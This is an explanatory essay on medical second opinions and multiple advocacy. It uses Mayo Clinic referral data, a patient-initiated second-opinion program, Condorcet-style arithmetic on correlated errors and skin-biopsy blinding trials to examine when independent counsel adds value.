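# Medical second opinions and multiple advocacy as evidence on the value of independent counsel

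## What independent counsel is and why it can help

Independent counsel is advice on a decision from someone whose judgment does not rest on that of an adviser already consulted. For example, a patient facing surgery may ask another surgeon, and a president weighing an intervention may hear from more than one department. Seeking such advice takes time and money, and *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* lists delayed treatment, confused patients and heavier workloads for doctors among the drawbacks. Whether independent counsel is worth these drawbacks depends on what the extra adviser adds. Researchers have studied this closely in medicine, where the practice is called a second opinion, and in foreign policy, where one version is called multiple advocacy.

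### Second opinions and multiple advocacy

A second opinion is a judgment on a patient's diagnosis or treatment by a doctor other than the one who gave the first. *Seeking a second medical opinion* (Shmueli, Davidovitch and colleagues, 2017), a telephone survey in Israel, sorts second opinions by whether the patient asks for one, hoping to confirm what the first doctor said, the first doctor wants a colleague's view, or a rule requires it. The best-known rules of this kind date from the 1970s, when American insurers began to require another doctor's view before they would pay for certain elective operations. According to *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, many hospitals routinely require a second reading of pathology slides and scans. In Germany, patients with statutory insurance have had a right to a free second opinion before a hysterectomy or a tonsil operation since December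 2018, but they decide whether to use it, as *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* explains.

The origin of a second opinion matters because it affects which cases reach the second doctor. In the Israeli survey, doubt about the diagnosis or proposed treatment made up 38% of the reasons patients gave, while the search for a sub-specialist and poor communication with the first doctor made up 19% each. A hospital that rereads every slide doesn't select cases in this way. Studies of patients who seek second opinions themselves are therefore open to selection bias, the distortion that comes from studying cases that aren't typical.

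Several medical papers include independence in their definition of a second opinion. *Second opinions in medical oncology*, for example, defines it as an independent view from an expert in the same field. It seems better to leave independence out of the definition, because whether the second doctor is independent varies from case to case. Of the Israeli patients, 17% chose their second specialist on the recommendation of their family doctor and 11% on that of another consultant, who may in some cases have been the first doctor.

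In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the American political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a system in which a leader hears advocates with comparable resources argue for competing policies. The leader must ensure that each serious option has an advocate and make up for any disparity in the advocates' resources.

### What another adviser can add

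The most obvious benefit of independent counsel is that it can catch errors. If one surgeon misreads a scan, another who reads it afresh may read it correctly. This works only to the extent that the two don't make the same mistake, so the second adviser needs to be independent, meaning that their errors come neither from the first adviser's judgment nor from a source both rely on. A doctor who hears the first diagnosis before looking may drift toward it. Researchers have tested for this effect by having skin biopsies read again with and without the first diagnosis. Two doctors who never speak can also make the same mistake if both trust the same faulty laboratory report.

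Correlated errors are mistakes that advisers tend to make on the same cases. Lost independence is only one cause, so keeping advisers independent reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. For example, two pathologists in different cities who have no contact and share no source will both misjudge a malignant growth that looks harmless to nearly everyone.

An adviser can also have a different interest in the outcome. Suppose a surgeon earns a fee for each operation, and a colleague on the same terms reviews the case from scratch. The colleague may judge the case independently and still lean toward operating. Advisers have different incentives when they do not all stand to gain from the same answer. Incentives were a concern from the start. *Results of a patient-oriented second opinion program in Germany* traces the American insurers' rules to regional differences in practice and excessive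 rates of surgery. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* describes a service in which patients first see an orthopedic surgeon who does not specialize in the spine and a physiatrist (a doctor of rehabilitation), so neither has a spinal operation of their own to recommend.

A reviewer who doesn't share the first doctor's interests still has interests of their own. Shmueli and colleagues call the insurers' programs a cost-containment measure, and a reviewer who works for the payer has a reason to say no. According to *Orthopedic surgeons' and neurologists' attitudes towards second opinions*, reviews of this kind substantially cut the number of procedures. That could be because reviewers stopped needless operations or because they refused useful ones to save money.

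Finally, another adviser may know something that the first did not. A sub-specialist may have seen forty cases of a disease that the generalist has seen once, or may order a test that nobody had thought of. This benefit depends on access to raw information, such as the slide, the scan or the intercepted message itself, rather than somebody's account of it. An adviser who sees only a summary can catch bad reasoning but is unlikely to notice what the summary leaves out.

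These conditions can conflict. The file that contains the raw scan usually also contains the first doctor's conclusion, so full access may reduce independence. One way around this is a blinded second opinion, in which the second doctor gets the material without the first opinion.

### Three advisers and a yes/no question

The mathematics of combining fallible judgments goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher whose 1785 *Essai* applied probability to the votes of juries and assemblies. According to Swetz and Barnett's *Mathematical Treasures*, he wanted to give citizens sufficient assurance that collective decisions were correct. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them right. If an odd number of voters are equally able, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and make their errors independently, then the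 majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 34.3 + 44.1 = 78.4% of the time. With five such advisers, the majority would be right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven, 92.2%.

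The three advisers are all right 34.3% of the time and all wrong 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time, so they agree on 37% of questions. When they agree, they are right in 34.3 out of 37 cases, or 92.7%. When they split two to one, the majority is right in 44.1 cases for every 18.9 in which it is wrong, or 70% of the time. That is no better than one adviser alone, because the dissenter cancels out one of the other two. All of the gain from having three advisers therefore comes from the cases where they agree.

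Now suppose that on half the questions, only one of the three forms a view and the other two repeat it. That view is still right 70% of the time. The counts for 2,000 questions are as follows.

| | All three right | Two right | One right | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions with separate judgments | 343 | 441 | 189 | 27 |
| 1,000 questions with one repeated judgment | 700 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
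| All 2,000 questions | 1,043 | 441 | 189 | 327 |

The majority is now right on 1,043 + 441 = 1,484 questions, or 74.2%. The three agree on 1,043 + 327 = 1,370 questions and are right on 1,043 of those, or 76.1%.

Copying has lowered the majority's accuracy by only 4.2 percentage points, which a person keeping track of decisions might never notice, but it has made unanimous answers much less reliable. They were wrong about 7 times in 100 without copying and are wrong about 24 times in 100 with it. Unanimity has also become nearly twice as common, rising from 37% of questions to 68.5%. The person taking advice therefore sees more consensus but has less reason to trust it, and can't tell from three identical answers whether they came from three judgments or one.

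The same calculation works for two opinions, which is what most patients have, rather than three. Two independent doctors who are each right 70% of the time agree in 58% of cases, and when they agree they are right 84.5% of the time. If one doctor repeats the other's opinion in half the cases, their accuracy when they agree falls to 75.3%. When two equally good doctors disagree on a yes/no question, each is equally likely to be right, so the disagreement is a reason for caution but doesn't show which doctor is right.

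Hard cases reduce the benefit of consulting several advisers much as copying does, even when no adviser has heard another's view. If the three advisers are each right 90% of the time on an easy half of the questions and 50% of the time on a hard half, they still average 70%. But their majority is right only 73.6% of the time, and their unanimous answers are right 87.1% of the time.

### What theorists have made of dependence

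Condorcet knew his assumptions were strong. In a passage translated in Barnett's *The French Connection*, he assumes that voters are equally discerning, do not influence one another and give their honest opinion. The absence of influence corresponds to independence, and honesty is at least related to the condition on incentives. He dropped these two assumptions in a later part of his book because he thought the theory would otherwise have no practical use. Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* lists the topics of that part, including the practice of counting the votes of relatives in an assembly as a single vote. This is a crude remedy, but it does address the problem of correlated errors.

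Modern work on dependence often uses an opinion leader, who does not vote but whom the voters may follow. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, credits one of the earliest such models to Boland, Proschan and Tong. Each voter follows the leader with some fixed probability and otherwise uses their own judgment. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as able as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of that probability (0 means no connection and 1 means the votes always match). If voters follow the leader half the time, the correlation is therefore 0.25. It is 0.5 for the three advisers above because they copy on the same questions, whereas Karge's voters each decide separately when to follow.

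When enough voters follow a leader, a very large group is no more accurate than the leader alone. Goodin and Spiekermann, as Karge reports, found that for voters who are right 70% of the time on a yes/no question, the threshold is two in seven, or about 29%. When the leader is wrong, only the voters who do not follow can be right, and 70% of those are. If more than two-sevenths of the voters follow, that 70% is less than half of the whole group, so a very large group of advisers is wrong whenever its leader is.

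Below such limits, much of the theorem still holds. Krishna Ladha took up the question in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1991), and *More, better or different?* (2024) credits him with proving a jury theorem for dependent voters. Karge describes his condition as a limit on the average correlation between voters. Kaniovski (2008) proved that, in one natural model, positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy and negative correlation raises it. Negative correlation means that advisers tend to fail on different cases, which is a reason to prefer a second adviser with different training to a copy of the first. In the same model, enlarging a positively correlated jury can lower its accuracy before raising it. But Kaniovski also found a family of cases in which correlation doesn't affect accuracy, so the correlation alone doesn't determine how much accuracy is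 lost.

The advisers' ability matters too. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that adding much weaker voters can lower a small group's accuracy. One adviser who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two others who are each right 60% of the time, because the three together are right only 79.2% of the time. Advice to consult more people often leaves out that the extra people should be nearly as good as the first, or that the person deciding should not go by majority vote.

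### The choice of cases

The ten cases that follow come from medicine, foreign policy and AI-assisted diagnosis. Because they were chosen deliberately, they cannot show how often extra counsel helps in general. In medicine, large numbers of patients have two recorded opinions, and sometimes there is also a reference standard, the diagnosis that researchers treat as correct when they score both. Foreign policy has far fewer decisions, none of which can be rerun, and historians study the disasters most often, but there is a record of who argued for what in front of whom. AI models are included because researchers now test them in the second doctor's role.

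The same questions apply to each case. Did the later adviser form a judgment without knowing the earlier one's answer or relying on the same source? What did each adviser stand to gain or lose from the answer? Did the advisers see the raw information or someone's summary of it?

Where the evidence allows, counsel can also be judged by who turned out to be right, and the satisfaction of the person who sought it is a poor guide to that. Of the Israeli patients who sought a second opinion, 56% reported that it differed from the first and 91% preferred it, but the survey could not show whether either doctor was right.

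## Mayo Clinic referrals and an employee program: how often the second doctor differs

Medical records are a more reliable basis for counting how often two doctors differ than patients' memories, which the Israeli survey relied on. Two American studies used records to calculate a discrepancy rate, the share of cases in which the second opinion differs from the first. One covers patients whom primary care clinicians referred to the Mayo Clinic, an academic medical center in Minnesota, and the other covers a service through which employees could ask for an outside expert's opinion.

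### The Mayo Clinic referrals

Van Such, Lohr and Beckman (2017), in *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals*, reviewed the records of 286 patients whom physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had referred to Mayo Clinic in 2009 and 2010. They compared each patient's diagnosis at referral with the final one. The two diagnoses were the same in 36 cases (12%). The final diagnosis was a better defined or refined version of the first in 188 cases (66%) and distinctly different in 62 (21%). Allowing only for sampling error, the true share of distinctly different diagnoses could be between about 17% and 26%.

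*Why second opinions are good for patients* (Roth, 2017), the script of a Mayo video, gives an example of a distinctly different diagnosis, in which a patient's supposed gastrointestinal problem turns out to be endocrine. Refined diagnoses are harder to interpret. If a patient referred for anemia was found to have anemia from a bleeding ulcer, that would presumably count as a refinement, but few people would say that the first clinician had made a mistake. The referral diagnosis was also only presumed, since the clinician was asking for help with the case. Much of the 66% may therefore reflect specialists doing what the referring clinicians asked.

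The results depend heavily on how researchers define the categories. Grahovac and Gavazzi compared referral and discharge diagnoses for 1,040 patients in an older study and counted 61.5% as fully in accord, about five times Mayo's share. They judged 13.9% of the referral diagnoses wrong, which is much closer to Mayo's 21%. Another 14% were similar, and the remaining 10.6% were vague or named only a symptom, such as a fever of unknown origin. Their patients were surely different from Mayo's, but the comparison suggests that the share of outright reversals varies less between studies than the share of confirmations.

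The Mayo researchers also totaled the cost of each referral visit and of Mayo's care over the first 30 days. Care for patients who received a different diagnosis cost significantly more than care for either of the other two groups. The consumer newsletter Bottom Line put the average for a confirmed diagnosis at $1,288. The difference may arise because a new diagnosis calls for new tests and treatment, or because patients who had the most tests were the most likely to get a new diagnosis. The total leaves out what a patient would have spent on treatment for the wrong disease. James Naessens, who led the research, argued in the Mayo Clinic's press release that the alternative to the extra cost "could be deadly", but the study did not follow anyone who went without a referral.

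Mayo opened the same press release with a larger number, announcing that as many as 88% of patients went home with a new or refined diagnosis. That counts everyone except the 12% whose diagnosis stayed the same (the exact share, 250 of 286, is 87%). On the day of publication, the news agency UPI left out "refined" and reported that nearly 88% of patients seeking a second opinion go home with a new diagnosis. Fox 9's *88 percent of Mayo Clinic referrals for 2nd opinion get new diagnosis* makes the same mistake in its headline, but not in its opening sentence. Three weeks later, Best Doctors' *A Second Opinion Could Save Your Life* (2017) said that nearly nine in ten patients went home with "a different diagnosis", about four times the 21% that the researchers had put in that category. All three articles also gave the 21% figure, so a careful reader could have caught the error.

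### The Best Doctors program

Best Doctors, which published that last article, provides second opinions as a benefit paid for by employers and insurers. Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015), in *Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program*, analyzed the 6,791 opinions that patients requested and received through it in 2011 and 2012. Staff asked each patient why they wanted another opinion and collected their complete medical records. A trained physician then summarized the case, identified the key unanswered questions and sent it to a specialist. The patient received the specialist's assessment to discuss with their own doctor.

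Nurses decided whether each second opinion confirmed, clarified or changed the original diagnosis and treatment. The diagnosis changed in 14.8% of cases and the treatment in 37.4%. Both changed in 10.6%, so at least one changed in 41.6% (14.8 + 37.4 − 10.6).

Physicians estimated that the opinions had a moderate or major clinical impact on the diagnosis in 20.9% of cases and on the treatment in 30.7%. The diagnosis figure is higher than the share of diagnoses that changed, so in at least 6 cases in 100 the physicians must have given a moderate or major rating to an opinion that didn't change the diagnosis. That can be reasonable, since a clarification can matter a great deal, but the ratings are estimates of importance and don't measure what happened to patients. Of the 2,683 patients who answered a survey, only 61.2% planned to follow the recommendations.

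| | Van Such and colleagues | Meyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinions | 286 | 6,791 |
| Who asked | Primary care clinician | Patient |
| What the second doctor worked from | Visit and new tests | Records and a summary |
| Same or confirmed diagnosis | 12% | 56.8% |
| Refined or clarified | 66% | 17% |
| Different or changed | 21% | 14.8% |

The remaining 11% of Best Doctors cases fall into none of the three groups. The two studies differ far more in how often the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis than in how often the second doctor replaced it. The older referral study differed in the same way. One likely reason is that many Best Doctors patients already had a settled diagnosis, and 41.3% mainly wanted help choosing a treatment. Another is that a specialist who reads a file can't examine the patient, and so has less opportunity to refine the diagnosis.

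### The range across studies

*Patient-Initiated Second Opinions*, a systematic review by Payne, Singh and colleagues (2014), found seven articles that reported how often the two opinions agreed. The second opinion typically confirmed the first, but between 10% and 62% of second opinions brought a major change in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. The Mayo Clinic and employee program results both fall within this range, but it is so wide that many other results would too.

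A later review, *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, drew on 17 such articles and shows that some of this spread comes from differences between specialties and from whether minor disagreements are counted. In general medicine, second opinions confirmed 50% to 57% of diagnoses and changed 13% to 15%. At an eye hospital, the two doctors agreed on surgery in 67.9% of cases. Among surgical cancer patients whose two opinions researchers could compare directly, the advice was identical for 68%, with a major discrepancy for 16% and a minor one for 16%.

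Second opinions also change treatment advice more often than diagnoses. Payne and colleagues found this in general, and in the later review's lung cancer study, second opinions changed 9% of diagnoses, 13% of cancer stages and 37% of treatment advice. Doctors who agree that a patient has a certain cancer can still reasonably disagree about surgery, because the choice depends on how they weigh risks and on what the patient wants. A different treatment recommendation is therefore weaker evidence of error than a different diagnosis.

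The later review's most striking claim, that discrepancies could have a major impact on outcomes "in up to 58% of cases", comes from the same lung cancer study. The 58% is 53 of the 91 discrepancies the study found. The study had about 190 patients, so at most about 28% of them had a discrepancy that could have a major impact.

Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, examined all 173 patients who came to a Dutch university hospital clinic for a second opinion over about two years. They found that 13% received a new diagnosis, meaning either a first diagnosis or one that differed from the earlier one. Of the 147 patients who arrived without a diagnosis, 21 received one. Of the 26 who already had a diagnosis, two (8%) received a different one, but 26 patients are too few for a confident comparison with Mayo's 21%. These results are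 in line with Payne and colleagues' finding that 90% of patients with poorly defined conditions remain undiagnosed after a second opinion.

### What pushes the rate up or down

Clinicians tend to refer the patients who puzzle them, so a study of referrals mostly covers hard cases. Naessens made a similar point to The Philadelphia Inquirer, which reported his team's results under the headline *20 percent of patients with serious conditions are first misdiagnosed, study says*. He said that "it's not going to be 20 percent wrong every time" a patient sees a doctor, because the people in his study had conditions serious enough to merit another look. The same article cites an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about 5% of adults who seek outpatient care each year.

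*Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a Swiss study, covered patients admitted to internal medicine who had not come for a second opinion. Their emergency and discharge diagnoses conflicted in 10.1% of cases, about half Mayo's rate. The researchers used their own definition of a discrepancy, so selection can't explain the whole gap. The odds of a discrepancy were about 70% lower when a specialist from outside emergency medicine joined the case early. This would be good evidence for extra counsel if doctors had called in the specialists at random, but they may have called them for the patients whose problem was easiest to assign to a specialty.

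Mayo's sample adds a further complication because it combined every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant with an equal number of randomly chosen patients referred by physicians. According to Mayo Clinic's *A Program of Physician Supervision to Improve the Quality of Patient Referrals*, the record of a later trial, investigators there had already found that referrals from nurse practitioners and physician assistants were of lower quality. The press release reports no significant difference in diagnostic agreement between the types of clinician. But with 143 patients in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points.

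Selection can also hide errors, because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to refer the patient. Discrepancy rates leave out patients who are never referred, and Naessens said he was troubled by those "we assume are not being referred at all".

Selection works differently when patients, rather than clinicians, ask for the second opinion. Across the studies in the later review, those who asked tended to be female, middle-aged, better educated and better off. They may have had better first doctors than average, which would lower the discrepancy rate. But according to MPR News' *Second opinions are often sought, but their value isn't clear*, 22.5% of the Best Doctors patients asked because their symptoms hadn't improved, and a patient whose treatment is failing is more likely than most to have the wrong diagnosis. (A later section covers cancer patients' reasons for asking,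 which include reassurance.) Burger and colleagues write that they avoided selection bias by including every patient who visited their clinic. This prevents bias in which of the clinic's patients they studied, but not in which patients came to the clinic.

The second doctor also sees the patient later, when a disease may be easier to recognize. In the Dutch clinic, the median gap between the last visit to an earlier doctor and the first visit for the second opinion was 97 days. Patients who got a diagnosis then waited a median of 64 days more for it. A disease can become much easier to recognize in five months. The later doctors also had more information, because they ordered imaging or other radiological tests for 49% of patients, and most of these tests were new rather than repeats. MRI scans, all of them new, provided relevant information for six of the eight patients who had one. If the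 first doctor had seen the patient on the later date with the same scans, they might well have reached the same diagnosis. A discrepancy of this sort is evidence for further testing and follow-up, but it is little evidence about the value of another person's judgment.

Institutions often evaluate their own second opinions. Mayo researchers compared the final diagnoses of Mayo doctors with those of outside clinicians, and Naessens used the results to argue that insurers should cover more second opinions. The data on Best Doctors came from the program itself, though Meyer and colleagues analyzed them independently. The Cleveland Clinic reports that 67% of its virtual second opinions recommend a change in diagnosis or treatment. Such figures could be biased without anyone cheating, because deciding whether a diagnosis is refined or distinctly different takes judgment, and staff have some reason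 to see their colleagues' work as an improvement. None of the 33 studies in the later review blinded its assessors.

Other pressures lower the rate of disagreement. In interviews described in *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, Dutch cancer doctors said they avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the referring physicians. The second doctors in both American studies also very likely knew the first diagnosis, since it would normally be in the referral or the file, and may have leaned toward it.

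The most serious gap is the lack of a reference standard. Van Such and colleagues use "final diagnosis" for the one Mayo reached, and nobody checked it against a later, more certain answer. Payne and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of second opinions is generally unknown. Hardeep Singh, who worked on both that review and the Best Doctors study, told MPR News that researchers don't know whether the first diagnosis or the second was correct, "or maybe both are wrong".

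Sometimes no such standard exists. Commentators on PSNet, an American patient safety website, discuss a case in which radiologists who already knew the outcome reviewed a chest X-ray and called it consistent with fluid on the lungs. The case's discussant had presented it as a dramatic diagnostic mistake. The commentators disagreed, because doctors often can't agree on whether a breathless patient's X-ray shows pneumonia or heart failure. They argued that a case can't count as a preventable mistake when there are no agreed criteria for the diagnosis.

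### Two doctors who are each right 80% of the time

A simple example shows how much the missing standard matters. Suppose two doctors answer the same yes/no question, such as whether a growth is cancerous. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 640 (0.8 × 0.8 × 1,000) and both are wrong in 40 (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000). They disagree in the other 320, or 32%, and each doctor is right in 160 of those.

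Suppose two doctors see the same 1,000 patients and each diagnoses 80% of them correctly. If they give the same wrong diagnosis to 40 patients, they disagree about 320. A clinic that treated the second opinion as final would record 320 errors by the first doctor, who actually made 200. It would wrongly blame the first doctor in 160 cases and miss the 40 in which both doctors were wrong. Patients who always switched to the second opinion would get the right diagnosis 80% of the time, the same as without it. So a discrepancy rate of 32%, well above Mayo's 21%, is compatible with a second doctor who is no better than the first.

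If the first doctor's ability stays at 80%, the discrepancy rate falls as the second doctor's ability rises.

| Second doctor is right | The two disagree | Second doctor is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 44% | 27% |
| 80% of the time | 32% | 50% |
| 95% of the time | 23% | 83% |

If first doctors are right more often than not, less accurate second doctors will disagree with them more often. A clinic that advertises how often it changes diagnoses would therefore see that rate rise if its doctors got worse.

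The disagreement rate depends just as much on how hard the cases are. If both doctors are right 95% of the time on routine cases and 60% of the time on puzzling ones, they disagree on 9.5% of the routine cases and 48% of the puzzling ones. Copying lowers the rate without making either doctor more accurate. If the second doctor repeats the first opinion in half of all cases, the two doctors who are each right 80% of the time disagree only 16% of the time.

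Real diagnosis usually has more than two possible answers. Mark Graber, who co-wrote the Best Doctors study, told The Washington Post that there are 10,000 diseases and only 200 to 300 symptoms. If the two 80% doctors never make the same wrong diagnosis, they disagree in 36% of cases. Each doctor is right in 44% of those disagreements, and neither is right in the remaining 11%, which is the possibility that Singh raised.

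A third opinion can help settle a disagreement. MPR News describes the case of the actress Rita Wilson, whose first pathologist found no cancer in her breast biopsies. A second pathologist diagnosed invasive lobular carcinoma, and a third agreed with the second. If the pathologists work independently and are each right 80% of the time, the two who agree are 80% likely to be right, by the same arithmetic as for the three advisers earlier. Before the third opinion, the second diagnosis was only 50% likely to be right, and it would have stayed at 50% if the third pathologist had simply copied it.

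## Skin biopsies read again with and without the first diagnosis

A discrepancy rate doesn't show which doctor was right, and in a clinic the second doctor often sees the patient months later, with new scans. Studies of skin biopsies can avoid both problems. A pathologist diagnoses a biopsy from a thin slice of tissue on a glass slide, which looks much the same a year later. Researchers can show one slide to dozens of pathologists, tell only some of them about an earlier diagnosis, and score every answer against an expert panel's. Because the pathologists all see the same slide and none of them gains from giving a particular answer, these studies come close to testing the effect of independence alone.

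The growths are melanocytic lesions, which arise from the skin's pigment cells and range from ordinary moles to melanoma. Joann Elmore, a professor of medicine at UCLA, began studying the subject after a biopsy of her own skin. Three pathologists read it independently, and their diagnoses ranged from benign to invasive melanoma.

### A five-class scale and a panel of three

Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, had 187 American pathologists read sets of slides from a pool of 240. Together they used an average of 10 different terms per slide. To make the answers comparable, the researchers sorted the terms into five classes by the risk to the patient and the treatment needed.

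| Class | Typical diagnosis | Suggested treatment | Readers who matched the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Common or mildly abnormal mole | None | 92% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | Remove with a margin under 5 mm | 25% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, or melanoma that has not grown into deeper skin | Remove with a margin of 5 mm to under 1 cm | 40% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | Remove with a margin of at least 1 cm | 43% |
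| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | As for class IV, possibly with a lymph node biopsy and further treatment | 72% |

These figures are worse than they would be in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately chose far more slides from the middle diagnostic classes than a laboratory normally sees. In practice, about 83% of all such skin biopsies are class I. Adjusting for the usual mix, Elmore and colleagues estimated that the panel would confirm 82.8% of ordinary diagnoses.

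The panel's three dermatopathologists (pathologists who specialize in skin) read each slide separately and then settled their differences through a structured discussion. All three also co-authored Elmore's studies. Nobody can check their answers against a biological test, because none exists for these growths.

Other experts might well have reached different answers. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight experienced pathologists to independently classify 792 suspicious growths from German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the growths, and there was no majority diagnosis for 9.1%. They were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded. Where there was no majority, the most experienced pathologist decided. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more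 often than anyone else on the panel, so a different arbiter would have produced somewhat different reference diagnoses.

Expert standards also change. According to *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-examined growths from 20 years earlier without knowing the old diagnoses. They classified about a third of those once called moles, mostly atypical ones, as melanoma.

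"Accurate" in these studies therefore means "in the same class as the panel". This is weaker than "correct", but it is good enough for comparing blinded with non-blinded readings, because the panel's mistakes affect the scores of both. Random mistakes by the panel would tend to shrink a real difference rather than create a false one. Elmore and colleagues also rescored their readers against the most common diagnosis among the participating dermatopathologists, and then among all 187 participants. The readers still misclassified more than 40% of the slides in each middle class.

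### Three readers who did or did not know the earlier diagnoses

In *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) compared blinded and non-blinded second opinions on 100 of the 240 slides, 20 from each class. The blinded opinions were existing readings by 74 dermatopathologists who had not known anyone else's diagnosis. For the non-blinded opinions, those readings served as the first diagnoses, and another 151 dermatopathologists gave the second and third. The second reader saw the first diagnosis, and the third saw both earlier ones.

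The researchers then combined each set of three readings into a single diagnosis. If at least two readers chose the same class, that class became the combined diagnosis. Otherwise the researchers took the middle of the three, so readings of II, III and V would count as III.

| | One reader | Three blinded readers | Three non-blinded readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis matches the panel's | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
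| All three readers agree | | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agree, when the combined diagnosis is wrong | | 19.0% | 29.9% |

Two extra readers raised accuracy by about four percentage points, whether or not they knew the earlier diagnoses. The pattern was the same when the researchers looked only at the 45 slides on which many readers had wanted a second opinion, and when they merged the five classes into three.

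Blinding could still affect accuracy. The margin of error for the blinded sets was about three points either way, which could hide a small benefit. Of the later readers in the non-blinded sets, 63% had read such slides for at least ten years, against 45% in the blinded sets. If this extra experience helped them, it could have masked a loss of accuracy from seeing the earlier diagnoses.

The larger effect was on agreement, with unanimity about ten percentage points more common when readers knew the earlier diagnoses. Readers can agree because they are all right, because the slide misleads them all in the same way, or because one follows another. Only the last requires knowing the earlier opinion, so comparing blinded with non-blinded readers tests their independence.

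Seeing the first diagnosis also made unanimity a little less trustworthy. Among the blinded sets, 30.8% of combined diagnoses were wrong and 19.0% of those wrong diagnoses were unanimous, so about 5.9% of all sets were unanimous and wrong, or about 12 in every 100 unanimous sets. The same calculation for the non-blinded sets gives 9.0% of all sets, or 15 in every 100 unanimous ones. The increase is in the same direction as in the earlier example of three advisers, but much smaller.

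Disagreement among the readers is also a useful warning that the combined diagnosis may be wrong. When it was wrong, at least one reader had dissented in 81% of the blinded sets but only 70% of the non-blinded ones. A treating doctor who saw only non-blinded opinions would therefore less often have had a reason to order another test.

The readers' errors were still related under blinding. If three readers who are each right 65.3% of the time made their errors independently, all three would be wrong in about 4.2% of cases (0.347 × 0.347 × 0.347), and they would often pick different wrong classes. The blinded readers all picked the same wrong class in about 5.9% of cases. They had no contact, so the likely causes are difficult slides and similar training.

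Kerr and colleagues also asked the readers to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Nearly 90% of ratings fell between 4 and 6, a range of two points. Third readers who agreed with both earlier diagnoses were on average 0.56 points more confident than those in sets with any disagreement. Some of this difference is justified, since easy slides produce both agreement and confidence. But the readers tended to be more confident when they agreed even if the diagnosis was wrong.

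One slide shows how this could harm a patient. The panel put it in class V, the most dangerous, but seven of its 16 non-blinded sets produced a combined diagnosis of class III or lower. Two of those seven were unanimous for class III, and a patient with either set of readings would have been undertreated despite having three matching opinions.

### A randomized trial of being swayed

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an earlier diagnosis influences a reader. Each of 149 dermatopathologists read a set of 18 slides without seeing any earlier diagnosis. At least 12 months later they read the same set again, without being told it was the same. For a random selection of slides, the researchers showed them another dermatopathologist's real diagnosis, which was always more severe or less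 severe than their own earlier one. For the remaining slides, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available. The two rounds produced 5,322 readings.

The trial needed some slides shown without an earlier diagnosis for comparison, because pathologists often change their diagnosis when they reread a slide. In the 2017 study, pathologists who reread a slide after at least eight months chose the same class only 67% of the time. Many readers in the trial would have changed their minds anyway, so the trial had to measure how many more did so after seeing someone else's diagnosis.

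Readers who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe class as readers who saw none, and those who saw a milder diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to move to a milder class. If 20 readers in 100 would have moved to a more severe class without seeing a diagnosis, about 30 would do so after seeing a more severe one.

Before the trial, 31% of the readers said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, but they were swayed too. According to MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known*, the relative risk of moving up was 1.29 for this group and 1.64 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups were almost equally likely to move down. A consultant's assurance that they ignored the first opinion is therefore weak evidence that they did.

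The earlier diagnosis also drew readers away from correct answers. Among readers who had matched the panel in the first round, seeing a more severe diagnosis nearly doubled the likelihood of choosing a more severe diagnosis than they had before (a relative risk of 1.96), MDedge reported. The relative risk was 1.46 for readers who had been wrong. These estimates are too imprecise to show that correct readers were easier to sway than incorrect ones.

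This looks inconsistent with Kerr's finding that non-blinded readers were as accurate as blinded ones. The explanation is how the researchers chose which diagnoses to show. According to the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis*, the diagnosis shown in the trial always differed from the reader's own. Only one class can match the panel's, so a reader who had been right was always shown a wrong diagnosis. In Kerr's sets, readers saw the earlier pathologist's actual diagnosis, which was right about two-thirds of the time and was often what the new reader would have chosen anyway.

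As in the earlier examples of two equally able doctors, a reader who sometimes defers to the other gains about as many correct answers as they lose. Their accuracy stays about the same, but the two agree more often, and their agreement is a less reliable sign that they are right.

A competent colleague's diagnosis is evidence, so the second doctor isn't necessarily wrong to be swayed by it, and a doctor who has to make the final decision alone should probably give it some weight. The error comes afterwards, when the patient or the treating doctor counts the two opinions as independent.

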